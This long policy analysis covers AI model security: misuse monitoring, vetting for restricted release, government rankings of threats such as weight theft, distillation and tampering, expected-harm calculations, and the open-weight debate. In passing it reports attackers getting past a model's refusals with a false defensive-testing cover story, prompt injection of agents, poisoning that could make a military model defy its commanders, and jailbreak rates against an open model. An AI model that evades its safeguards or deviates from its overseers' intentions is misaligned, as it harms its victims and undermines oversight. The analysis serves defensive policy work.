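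CDT wants stricter limits. It argues that the importance of monitoring doesn't justify searching users' conversations indiscriminately, and recommends techniques that show staff only anonymous, combined data. These techniques help developers spot trends, such as a sudden rise in requests for scam letters, but are less useful for stopping a particular spy, because an investigator eventually has to find out which account is responsible and what it was used for. A reasonable compromise is to use combined data for routine monitoring and require staff to record a reason before opening an individual's conversations, although automatic scans would still process everyone's conversations.

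Researchers who test safeguards can trigger false alarms, so the draft recommends a "safe harbour", a published promise not to sue them or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. It also suggests paying for reports of flaws and giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards.

A safe harbour helps only if the monitoring staff know who the researchers are. The Chinese group pretended to be doing defensive testing, so a developer can't accept such a claim just because it appears in a prompt. Registering researchers in advance would solve this, but it would exclude those who need to stay anonymous or want to test how the service treats an ordinary customer.

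### Restricted release and vetting

Some harmful requests can't be distinguished from legitimate ones by their content. A defender who wants to find and repair a flaw in a widely used program asks for the same thing as a criminal who wants to exploit it. If a model is very good at finding such flaws, answering everyone helps attackers, but refusing everyone also denies defenders help. Under restricted release, the developer offers the model only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

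The second draft's examples of safeguards include limiting a model's most dangerous abilities to lower-risk users in settings that are easier to monitor, then gradually widening access. It gives the example of working with cybersecurity professionals to fix flaws before a general release. Anthropic's plan to limit Mythos to about 40 companies followed this approach.

Vetting has to establish more than an ordinary sign-up does. The developer must confirm that the applicant exists and is who it claims to be, which it can do through company records and known contacts. The applicant must show a legitimate purpose, such as responsibility for the software it wants to test, and identify which employees and contractors will use the model, so that access doesn't spread. It must also accept conditions such as closer monitoring and a ban on testing other people's systems without their consent. These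 checks would probably have exposed the invented security firm in the Chinese campaign if the developer had contacted the firm's supposed clients.

Restricting access also makes abuse much easier to detect. If 40 companies each gave 50 employees access, there would be 2,000 accounts, and the same detector would wrongly flag about 20. One investigator could review them all in a morning. Because there would be few false alarms and the developer would know whom to call, it could use a more sensitive detector.

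Vetting checks an organisation at one moment, after which the organisation has to control its own people and passwords. Every approved company adds staff who could misuse the model and accounts that outsiders could steal. The forum group that used Mythos, which included someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, is the only publicly reported case of outsiders reaching a restricted model. Anthropic's statement said it was investigating but did not confirm the details.

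Some evidence suggests that serious misuse of the most capable models has been rare so far. Only one case in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This is encouraging but only weak support for restriction. The report presents selected cases, not all the misuse Anthropic found, and the period it covers began months before Mythos was announced. Attackers may also have found cheaper, more accessible models good enough.

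Restricting access harms people whom the developer refuses or never considers. Large companies are the easiest to vet because they have legal departments, public records and existing contracts. A volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of businesses use may have none of these, yet may need help finding flaws more than any approved company does. A researcher in a country that the developer doesn't serve can't apply at all. Attackers will target these people's software too, and if a flaw in it becomes known, everyone who uses it is at risk.

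Developers could reduce this unfairness by accepting other evidence, such as a record of responsible reports or a reference from a university, and by letting unvetted people submit software for testing without using the model themselves. They should also explain refusals and have a different reviewer hear appeals. The draft's seven objectives include protection for researchers but no appeals procedure for rejected applicants or for honest customers whose accounts are closed by mistake. Some of those people will turn to downloadable models, which no developer monitors.

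## How governments rank the threats

Few government documents openly rank theft, distillation, tampering, hijacked agents and abuse of access. Most just list them. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill from July lists data poisoning, evasion (inputs designed to make a model misjudge what it sees), attacks on privacy, model theft, and attacks on a model's safety or access controls, and gives none of them priority. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also a bill, would start a three-year trial of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies that serve the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The threats it lists, also unranked, include foreign governments' misuse of American models, break-ins, extraction of capabilities and sabotage.

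The EU's AI Act openly ranks uses of AI rather than attacks on it. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it sorts systems into tiers of risk by their intended use, so a system that helps decide university admissions can face strict rules even if nobody has a reason to attack it. Where there is no open ranking, readers have to infer a government's priorities from what its documents stress and require.

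### What seven documents stress

The 2023 guidelines classify AI security risks by their consequences. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's web edition, a risk "should be treated as critical" if a compromise could cause physical or reputational damage, a serious loss of business, a leak of confidential information or legal trouble. The test applies to every kind of attack. The hospital's chatbot would meet it in three ways, through the leaked records, the altered dose and the booking service that stops working. Nearly every serious system meets this test, so it does little to help an owner decide what to fix first.

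The 2024 guidance from NSA and its partners comes closer to naming a priority, because it calls model weights "a particularly critical component to protect". The agencies' reason is that weights are costly to produce, which concerns the owner's loss rather than the harm a thief might do to others. Although the guidance treats weights as the most valuable asset, it does not necessarily put protecting them first. It also warns that leaving any relevant route undefended creates significant gaps, and its closing list of important measures begins with checking devices for intruders and keeping ordinary systems up to date.

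NIST AI 800-1 starts from harmful use and treats the security of model weights mainly as a way to prevent it. The objective on unauthorised access applies only "if necessary". NIST wrote that the second draft clarifies the importance of marginal risk throughout and supports proportional use by developers of open models. A developer whose model would add little danger if stolen therefore has less to protect.

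The EU's code of practice applies similar reasoning more explicitly by exempting a model from the code's security commitment if a more capable model can be downloaded.

American states have turned some of this advice into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, but the developer chooses the level of protection.

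New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so publicity from a reported incident is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

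Illinois imposes the most direct duty. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that, from the same day, large developers must adopt safeguards to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that this is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. Audits could make a difference because outsiders can seldom check whether a developer has kept its promises.

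| Document | Status | What it stresses or requires | Apparent priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 2023 | Voluntary | Treat a risk as critical if a compromise would have serious consequences | Severity, whatever the attack |
| NSA and partners, 2024 | Voluntary | Weights are "particularly critical" | Theft |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary, unfinished | Protect weights in proportion to the risk of misuse | Harmful use |
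| EU code of practice | Voluntary, supplements the AI Act | Security against named attackers, unless a better model is free to download | Theft and harmful use of the most capable models |
| California, SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan to secure unreleased weights | Theft and tampering before release |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | The gravest incidents, whatever the route |
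| Illinois | Law from January 2027 | Safeguard weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | Theft and tampering |

These documents cover model weights in more detail than any other asset and hardly mention hijacked agents or stolen accounts, partly because of their intended readers. Five of the seven are mainly for companies that build models, which own few things more valuable than the weights. The NSA's 2024 guidance is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own systems, but they usually hold a copy of the weights too. Unreleased weights also have one owner and a few known locations, so it is much easier to write a legal duty to protect them than a law covering every email an agent might read.

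### One defence act with two rankings

A government's ranking of threats depends on whose systems are at stake. The US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, sets different priorities for the Pentagon's own AI than for the AI industry.

Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI that the Pentagon uses. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) gives tampering, data leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks as examples of the threats the policy must address. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds counterfeit parts, data poisoning and unauthorised access. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, and Apollo Research's summary of it stresses insiders, poisoning and tampering.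 Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the Pentagon must write this framework into its procurement rules and its certification scheme for contractors, so companies that develop or host AI for the military will have to comply.

In section 6601, which covers advanced AI in general, Congress stressed theft by other states. Most of this AI belongs to private companies.

The two rankings are consistent because they reflect different priorities. An altered AI system endangers a commander who relies on it, but the system works just as well for the commander if a second copy is running in another country. A government that wants to keep its industry ahead of a rival's is more concerned about copying than alteration.

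### Section 6601 and the missing guidance

Section 6601 orders the director of the NSA to develop guidance for defending AI technologies against theft by "nation-state adversaries". The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The guidance must do three things:

- Identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on what is unique about protecting it from theft or sabotage by states.
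- Identify the parts of the supply chain and the development process that would help an adversary make progress on its own AI, or give it a chance to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of someone else's.
- Identify strategies for detecting such attacks, responding to them and recovering from them.

The main duty mentions only theft. Sabotage appears in the list of contents, which suggests that Congress considered it the lesser concern. The section does not cover criminals, disgruntled employees acting alone or people who steal ordinary accounts.

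An earlier bill with the same aim was much more demanding. U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook", with a first report to Congress after 90 days and a final one, including a public version, after 270. The agency would also have had to determine which levels of security need government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. The bill's definition of theft included the "exploitation of public interfaces", which would cover distillation. Section 6601 does not define theft or set a deadline, and it lets the NSA publish the guidance "at unclassified or classified levels".

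Under the earlier bill's timetable, a final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. No public guidance matching section 6601 seems to have appeared. NSA's public list, *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, has no such title between 22 July and 23 November 2026. Its entries for January to mid-July cover AI supply chains, agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. NSA also published nothing on section 6601's subject in the weeks after the act became law.

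The nearest public document is the distillation advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. It covers one way foreign companies acquire American capabilities, but offers little help to a developer that wants to keep an intelligence service away from its servers. Congress allowed a classified version of the guidance, and the NSA keeps some documents behind a military access card, so the agency may have finished the guidance and shared it privately. Smaller developers and university laboratories would be the least likely to see it.

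Officials' private actions may be better evidence of their priorities than their published guidance. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a statement in which the NSA denied that it was slowing down advances in technology and said it was helping the companies to defend themselves. Both accounts suggest that the agency ranks theft by states among the most serious threats.

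### Criteria for a ranking

Six criteria recur in these documents and in the arguments about them:

- Likelihood is the chance that an attack succeeds in a given period or, for common attacks, the number of successes to expect.
- Severity is the harm that one success causes. The answer depends on whose harm counts. Nee's list of what a developer risks when its weights leak includes lost intellectual property, harm to privacy and penalties from regulators, and two of those three fall on the developer itself.
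- Reversibility is how far the victim can stop the harm or restore what was there before.
- Attacker capacity is the skill, money and time an attack takes, which RAND's five classes measure. An attack that only a few states can carry out will be rare, but those states are also the hardest to stop.
- Marginal risk leaves out any harm that an attacker could do just as well without the model. If a criminal can write equally good scam letters with a free model, stealing a better one adds little to the harm from scam letters.
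- Cost of protection includes lost convenience and slower research as well as money. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors its security requirements.

Governments tend to apply one or two of these criteria at a time. The 2023 guidelines use severity, section 6601 focuses on highly capable attackers, and NIST stresses marginal risk. Each choice gives more weight to a different threat, as an example with invented numbers shows.

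### A ranking with invented numbers

Suppose that a developer estimates the harm from three threats to its model over one year, in arbitrary units. Theft of the weights has a 2% chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of harm. Abuse of accounts happens 50 times a year and causes half a unit each time. Tampering has a 10% chance and would cause 100 units. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected harm:

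Theft: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

Account abuse: 50 × 0.5 = 25

Tampering: 0.10 × 100 = 10

Account abuse comes first, although a single theft would do 2,000 times as much harm as a single case of abuse.

Suppose anyone can download a free model that already gives attackers 80% of the capability of the developer's model. If harm is proportional to capability, the developer's model accounts for only the remaining 20% of the harm from theft and account abuse. Tampering is different because its victims rely on one particular system. A free model doesn't help an attacker who wants to change the dose that a hospital's chatbot recommends.

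| Threat | Expected harm | Expected harm with a free model available |
|---|---|---|
| Account abuse | 25 | 5 |
| Theft of weights | 20 | 4 |
| Tampering | 10 | 10 |

Tampering moves from last place to first, and nothing about the developer's own model or security has changed.

The ranking is sensitive to the yearly likelihood of theft, which nobody knows. Theft would overtake account abuse in the first column if that likelihood were above 2.5% instead of 2%, and tampering in the second column if it were above 5%. Experience can't settle which figure is right, because three years without a theft would be likely either way. The chance is 94% at 2% a year and 86% at 5%. Anyone who presents such a ranking should show how small a change would reverse it.

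The order in which to adopt security measures also depends on their cost and how much harm they prevent, not just on how the threats rank. Suppose that requiring a second person to approve every change costs 1 unit a year and halves the harm from tampering, while isolated storage for the weights costs 8 units and halves the harm from theft. The approval rule saves 5 units in either column, five times its cost. Isolated storage saves 10 units without the free model, slightly more than it costs, but only 2 with it. The developer should therefore adopt the approval rule first, even in the column where tampering is the smallest of the three threats.

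### What the calculation leaves out

The assumption that harm is proportional to capability is doubtful. It is roughly right for scam letters, since a slightly better letter fools slightly more people, but it could be badly wrong for the gravest misuse. If a dangerous project has ten steps and a free model can help with eight of them, the attacker may still fail. A stolen model that can also do the last two would then account for all the harm, rather than a fifth of it.

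The calculation leaves out lost national advantage. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that the theft of unreleased models is the real risk to American interests, and cites estimates that Chinese AI trails by only 7 to 10 months. A theft could close a gap of that size overnight without injuring anyone. The September advisory likewise describes distillation as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". An American official might assign a lost lead more units of harm than everything else in the table combined, while a hospital administrator in Brazil would assign it close to none. Concern for national advantage is probably the main reason American security agencies rank theft higher than a calculation based on victims would.

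Rare catastrophes are hard to fit in as well. Suppose that one theft in a thousand leads to a disaster of a million units:

0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 20

That one remote possibility doubles the expected harm from theft, and the estimate of one in a thousand is a guess. Averaging also equates a disaster that happens once in 50,000 years with a steady annual loss of 20 units, though a society could absorb the steady loss and might never recover from the disaster. A government can reasonably give such cases extra weight, but letting them decide the whole ranking is less reasonable, because a large enough imagined disaster would put any threat first. Tampering could also lead to disaster. Apollo Research points out that somebody who poisoned a military model's training data could make the model depart from its commanders' intentions.

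Finally, the threats overlap. For example, a thief with a stolen copy of the weights could develop prompt injections in private, with unlimited attempts, and then use them on agents that run the original model. Part of the harm from hijacked agents would then belong in the row for theft.

### The argument for protecting weights first

Many security specialists would put weights first whatever such a table showed. Their argument has four premises:

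1. Theft of the weights defeats every other safeguard.
2. Nobody can undo it.
3. Capable attackers will try.
4. No equal substitute for the stolen model exists.

If all four premises are true, a developer that spends its money on refusals, filters and monitoring before securing the weights is buying protections that an attacker can remove with a single theft of the weights. The fourth premise depends on how good downloadable models are. The other three can be tested separately.

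### Whether theft defeats every other safeguard

A thief can run the model without filters or account monitoring and train away its refusals, so theft defeats nearly everything a developer does to prevent harmful use. Defences that other people operate remain in place. A repaired software flaw stays repaired, and a bank that requires two signatures for a large payment still requires them. These defences have gaps, and the low-skilled attacker of February 2026 used several AI services to help break into devices with weak passwords. But money spent on strengthening likely victims' defences is useful against every model, whether stolen or freely available.

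The premise is false for safeguards against tampering and hijacking. Stealing a model doesn't change the original, and the hospital's approval rule for leaflets works as well after the theft as before. A hospital that rents its model gains very little from the developer's protection of the weights. "Weights first" can therefore be a rule for developers, and perhaps for governments that worry about developers, but not for the much larger number of organisations that only use AI.

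Attackers often don't need to steal a model's weights to misuse it. In 2025, a state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations after getting past the model's refusals with a cover story. Securing the weights still matters, because Anthropic caught the group and was able to shut it out and warn the victims. With a stolen copy, the group could have continued indefinitely without Anthropic knowing. Monitoring and weight security make each other more valuable, because monitoring leaves theft as the only way to avoid being caught, and weight security means attackers can only use the model through the monitored service.

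### Whether theft can be undone

A developer can close an account, replace a poisoned file and restore an agent's old permissions, but it cannot retrieve a copy of its weights from another country. Critics of the premise point out that time does some of the work instead, since newer models overtake a stolen one. Suppose that a stolen model causes 500 units of harm in its first year and half as much in each year after that:

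500 + 250 + 125 + … = 1,000

The total is the same 1,000 units as in the earlier example, so obsolescence limits the harm but gives the developer no control over it. If the developer discovers the theft after a year, half the harm is still to come, and nothing it does on its own servers will prevent any of it. The thief can also use the model to help develop its successor, and would then keep benefiting after the stolen model is obsolete.

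Other attacks also cause irreversible harm, but after most of them the owner can at least prevent further harm. If a patient overdoses because of an error in a hospital leaflet, correcting the leaflet does not cure that patient, but it does protect the next one.

The theft of model weights cannot be undone, which is a good reason to spend somewhat more on preventing it than the expected harm alone would justify. A developer that keeps its weights secure can still decide to publish them next year, but it loses that choice if they are stolen. How much more to spend is a matter of judgement.

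### Whether capable attackers will try

The NSA's December statement says foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

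These statements come from people whose institutions gain money and influence when the threat looks large, and the NSA's statement cites no incident. The companies' own behaviour is better evidence because they are spending money on the threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are responding. It also quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider, who believes that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Companies would be unlikely to recruit former intelligence officers to deal with amateur hackers. They may be overreacting, but they have access to internal logs that outsiders can't see.

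States have less reason to steal the weights of released models, because easier routes exist. Chinese companies have already got some of what they wanted, at little risk, by asking millions of questions through false accounts. That method doesn't work on models that a developer keeps to itself, because there is no public API to query. VandeHei's report about encryption concerns this kind of unreleased work. As developers hold back more of their best models, a state that wants those abilities will have fewer alternatives to breaking in or recruiting someone inside.

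The most serious difficulty is that protection may fail against the attackers who matter most. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels (SL3), which is enough against criminal syndicates but not against skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. The sources are anonymous, but the rating is consistent with the companies' own claims. If SL3 is the best protection available and states are the main danger, further spending on securing model weights might seem pointless until SL5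 exists.

RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A state can use an OC4 operation against a developer at SL3, but a developer at SL4 requires an OC5 operation, so the state has to give up another target that it wanted just as much. A developer can therefore deter a state without making theft impossible, as long as theft is difficult enough that the state prefers to use its best people elsewhere. A state will make that choice more readily if it can download a model that is nearly as good.

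## Whether restricting access works when capable models can be downloaded

The case for making weight security the first priority assumes that a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, cast doubt on that assumption. If a rogue actor can soon download a model as good as the one a company is guarding, weight security, model refusals and identity checks only delay the actor's access to those capabilities.

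Governments may already have accepted that restricting access won't work. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities from hostile actors.

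Time can still be worth buying, depending on how much of it there is and what people do with it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap between the best open-weight model and closed models at 93 days on 3 December 2026. It used an index that rates models from different years on one scale, and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open one. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

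The research group Epoch AI measured cybersecurity separately and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

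Timing explains part of the difference between three months and six or seven. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so Epoch's figure includes about seven weeks in which no better open model came out. When GLM-5.3 was released, the cybersecurity gap was about five months, still more than twice the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for a test whose questions are public, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap a user would notice.

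Developers also put their effort into different skills. Kimi K3, released in July, was 95 days behind overall by Raschka's measure but much weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder suggests that its developer, Moonshot, had trained it on Claude's answers about general subjects and programming but not hacking. Other open models are relatively stronger at hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model in cybersecurity.

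Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has longest tracked the gap in cybersecurity ability between open-weight models and the frontier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap at four months on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. A follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found in December that the gap was broadly unchanged.

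| Measurement | Subject | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months from Mythos 5's release to the open weights |

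Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A spy who steals an unreleased model could therefore gain a longer lead than any of these figures.

### The case for denial

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a prominent case for restricting access in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their policy nonproliferation and compare dangerous AI capabilities with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments have kept such weapons from most terrorists by controlling a few scarce inputs, and the paper proposes doing the same with AI. Governments would track advanced chips as they track uranium, developers would guard their model weights, and safeguards would stop customers from using the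 models for attacks.

Some supporters of restricting access worry most about attacks that are easier to carry out than to defend against. A new pathogen could spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine, and power grid operators are slow to replace old software. They argue that rival states share an interest in keeping capable AI from rogue actors, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist group can design a pathogen.

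A more modest argument is that restricting access helps even if it only delays attackers, because defenders who get a new capability months earlier can use it to find and repair weaknesses first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this happened with Anthropic's Mythos. The company gave selected defenders early access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3, the first comparable open model, arrived about five months later. Using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models, the researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI makes a similar argument, describing the gap as preparation time for defenders.

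### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider it brittle because it works only if every capable developer in the world takes part, and a single leak or defection can undo it. The knowledge needed to build models is already widespread, they write, and the cost of building them keeps falling. They also argue that nonproliferation concentrates power in the few companies and governments that may hold the best models. If everyone depends on a handful of models, a flaw in one of them affects a large part of society at once.

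Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means strengthening defences at the points where attacks arrive. A scam email may have the same text as a genuine marketing email, so a model can't distinguish them, but an email provider can check the sender and the link. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defenders to benefit from wide access, since software owners can find flaws with the same tools that criminals use.

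Supporters of open models also appeal to marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, found that most earlier studies of misuse had not compared open models with the tools attackers already had. The benefits are easier to show, and AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, and a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Defenders who aren't invited into a restricted programme can also use an open model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, though the safety group SaferAI replied that attackers move faster than defenders.

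The two sides conflict less than their slogans make it seem, because a government can guard chips and repair software at the same time. But they directly disagree about whether a developer should publish the next model's weights, because they disagree about four factual questions.

### How fast capabilities spread

Denying access is useful only if the gap between closed and open-weight models lasts. The measurements don't show it closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI's cybersecurity gap narrowed and then roughly held. A stable gap is compatible with both positions, because it delays public access to every capability by a few months but doesn't prevent it. In April 2026 only a few selected organisations could use a model that built sophisticated attacks by itself, but by September anyone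 could.

The gap also depends on policy. Effective chip controls should widen it, and so should blocking distillation if distillation explains much of the open models' progress. If neither widens it, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the knowledge spreads by itself. Repeated results on private tests, before and after a serious attempt at enforcement, would be good evidence of whether enforcement widens the gap.

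### Whether defenders use the delay

Suppose that a new kind of model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month:

| Repaired each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 729 | 590 |
| 20% | 512 | 328 |

Doubling the speed of repair during a three-month delay leaves fewer flaws than extending the delay by two months at the old speed. Defenders who work quickly benefit most from delay, so spending on repairs also makes restricting access more valuable.

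Defenders used the head start to find 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos, but that count doesn't measure how many they repaired or how many users installed the repairs. A fix published in open source code shows an attacker where the flaw was, and days or weeks can pass before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such fixes to develop working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, with about $1,000 of computing for each. A flaw can therefore be most exposed just after developers publish its fix. Delaying access to capable models won't solve this problem unless software makers also deliver updates faster.

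The events of autumn 2026 are hard to interpret. Early in October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, with little public evidence of new harm. A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

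Defenders find many of the vulnerabilities that are disclosed, so a rise in disclosures may mean the defence is working. It also gives overworked staff more to repair. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain. To settle the question, investigators would need four dates for each serious flaw: when a defender found it, when its maker repaired it, when most users installed the repair, and when an attacker first used it. If the first three usually fell inside the gap, restricting access would have been worthwhile.

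### Whether the worst misuse needs the newest model

Restricting access to the newest models does little to stop the many criminals who need neither a new model nor a new security flaw. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) observed in September that opportunistic attackers were succeeding with flaws that were years old, and that the number of attacks through previously unknown flaws had not yet risen.

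For harder tasks, a small difference in capability can be decisive, but that advantage can disappear within weeks. The British and American testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best American models gained complete control in 20 cases on average, whereas Kimi K3 did so in none. A criminal who needed complete control would have gained little from Kimi K3. But about three weeks after the testers published that result, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

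Most of this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities. The case for restricting access is stronger in biology, because a software update can't protect the public from a pathogen. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks and refused none of the sensitive ones. That doesn't show that a user could carry out an attack, which takes more than knowledge. Carefully supervised trials could compare how far people get on harmless substitute tasks with older models, newer models and no model. Incident reports should also record which model an attacker used, if any.

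### Whether computing power still limits attackers

Anyone can download the weights of a large model, but few people can run them at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the set costs $105 an hour. An amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could run the model for less than ten hours, while a criminal gang with $1 million could run it for more than a year.

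Most attackers would not need their own hardware, because hosting companies spread the cost over many customers. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. Smaller open models are also improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

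The need for computing power therefore does little to prevent a single attack, but it still limits large campaigns. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's capacity within three days. A gang that wanted to attack thousands of companies at once would also need many chips, and a hosting company might notice. A survey of seized criminal servers and hosting bills would show how often attackers run models on their own machines and how often they use rented ones, which matters because a hosting company can cut off a customer.

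### What governments have done about open-weight models

In the United States, the Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The administration largely accepted the objection by exempting published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before most of it was due to take effect. In July, it promised in its AI Action Plan to encourage open-weight models.

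On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department took a much stricter approach to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

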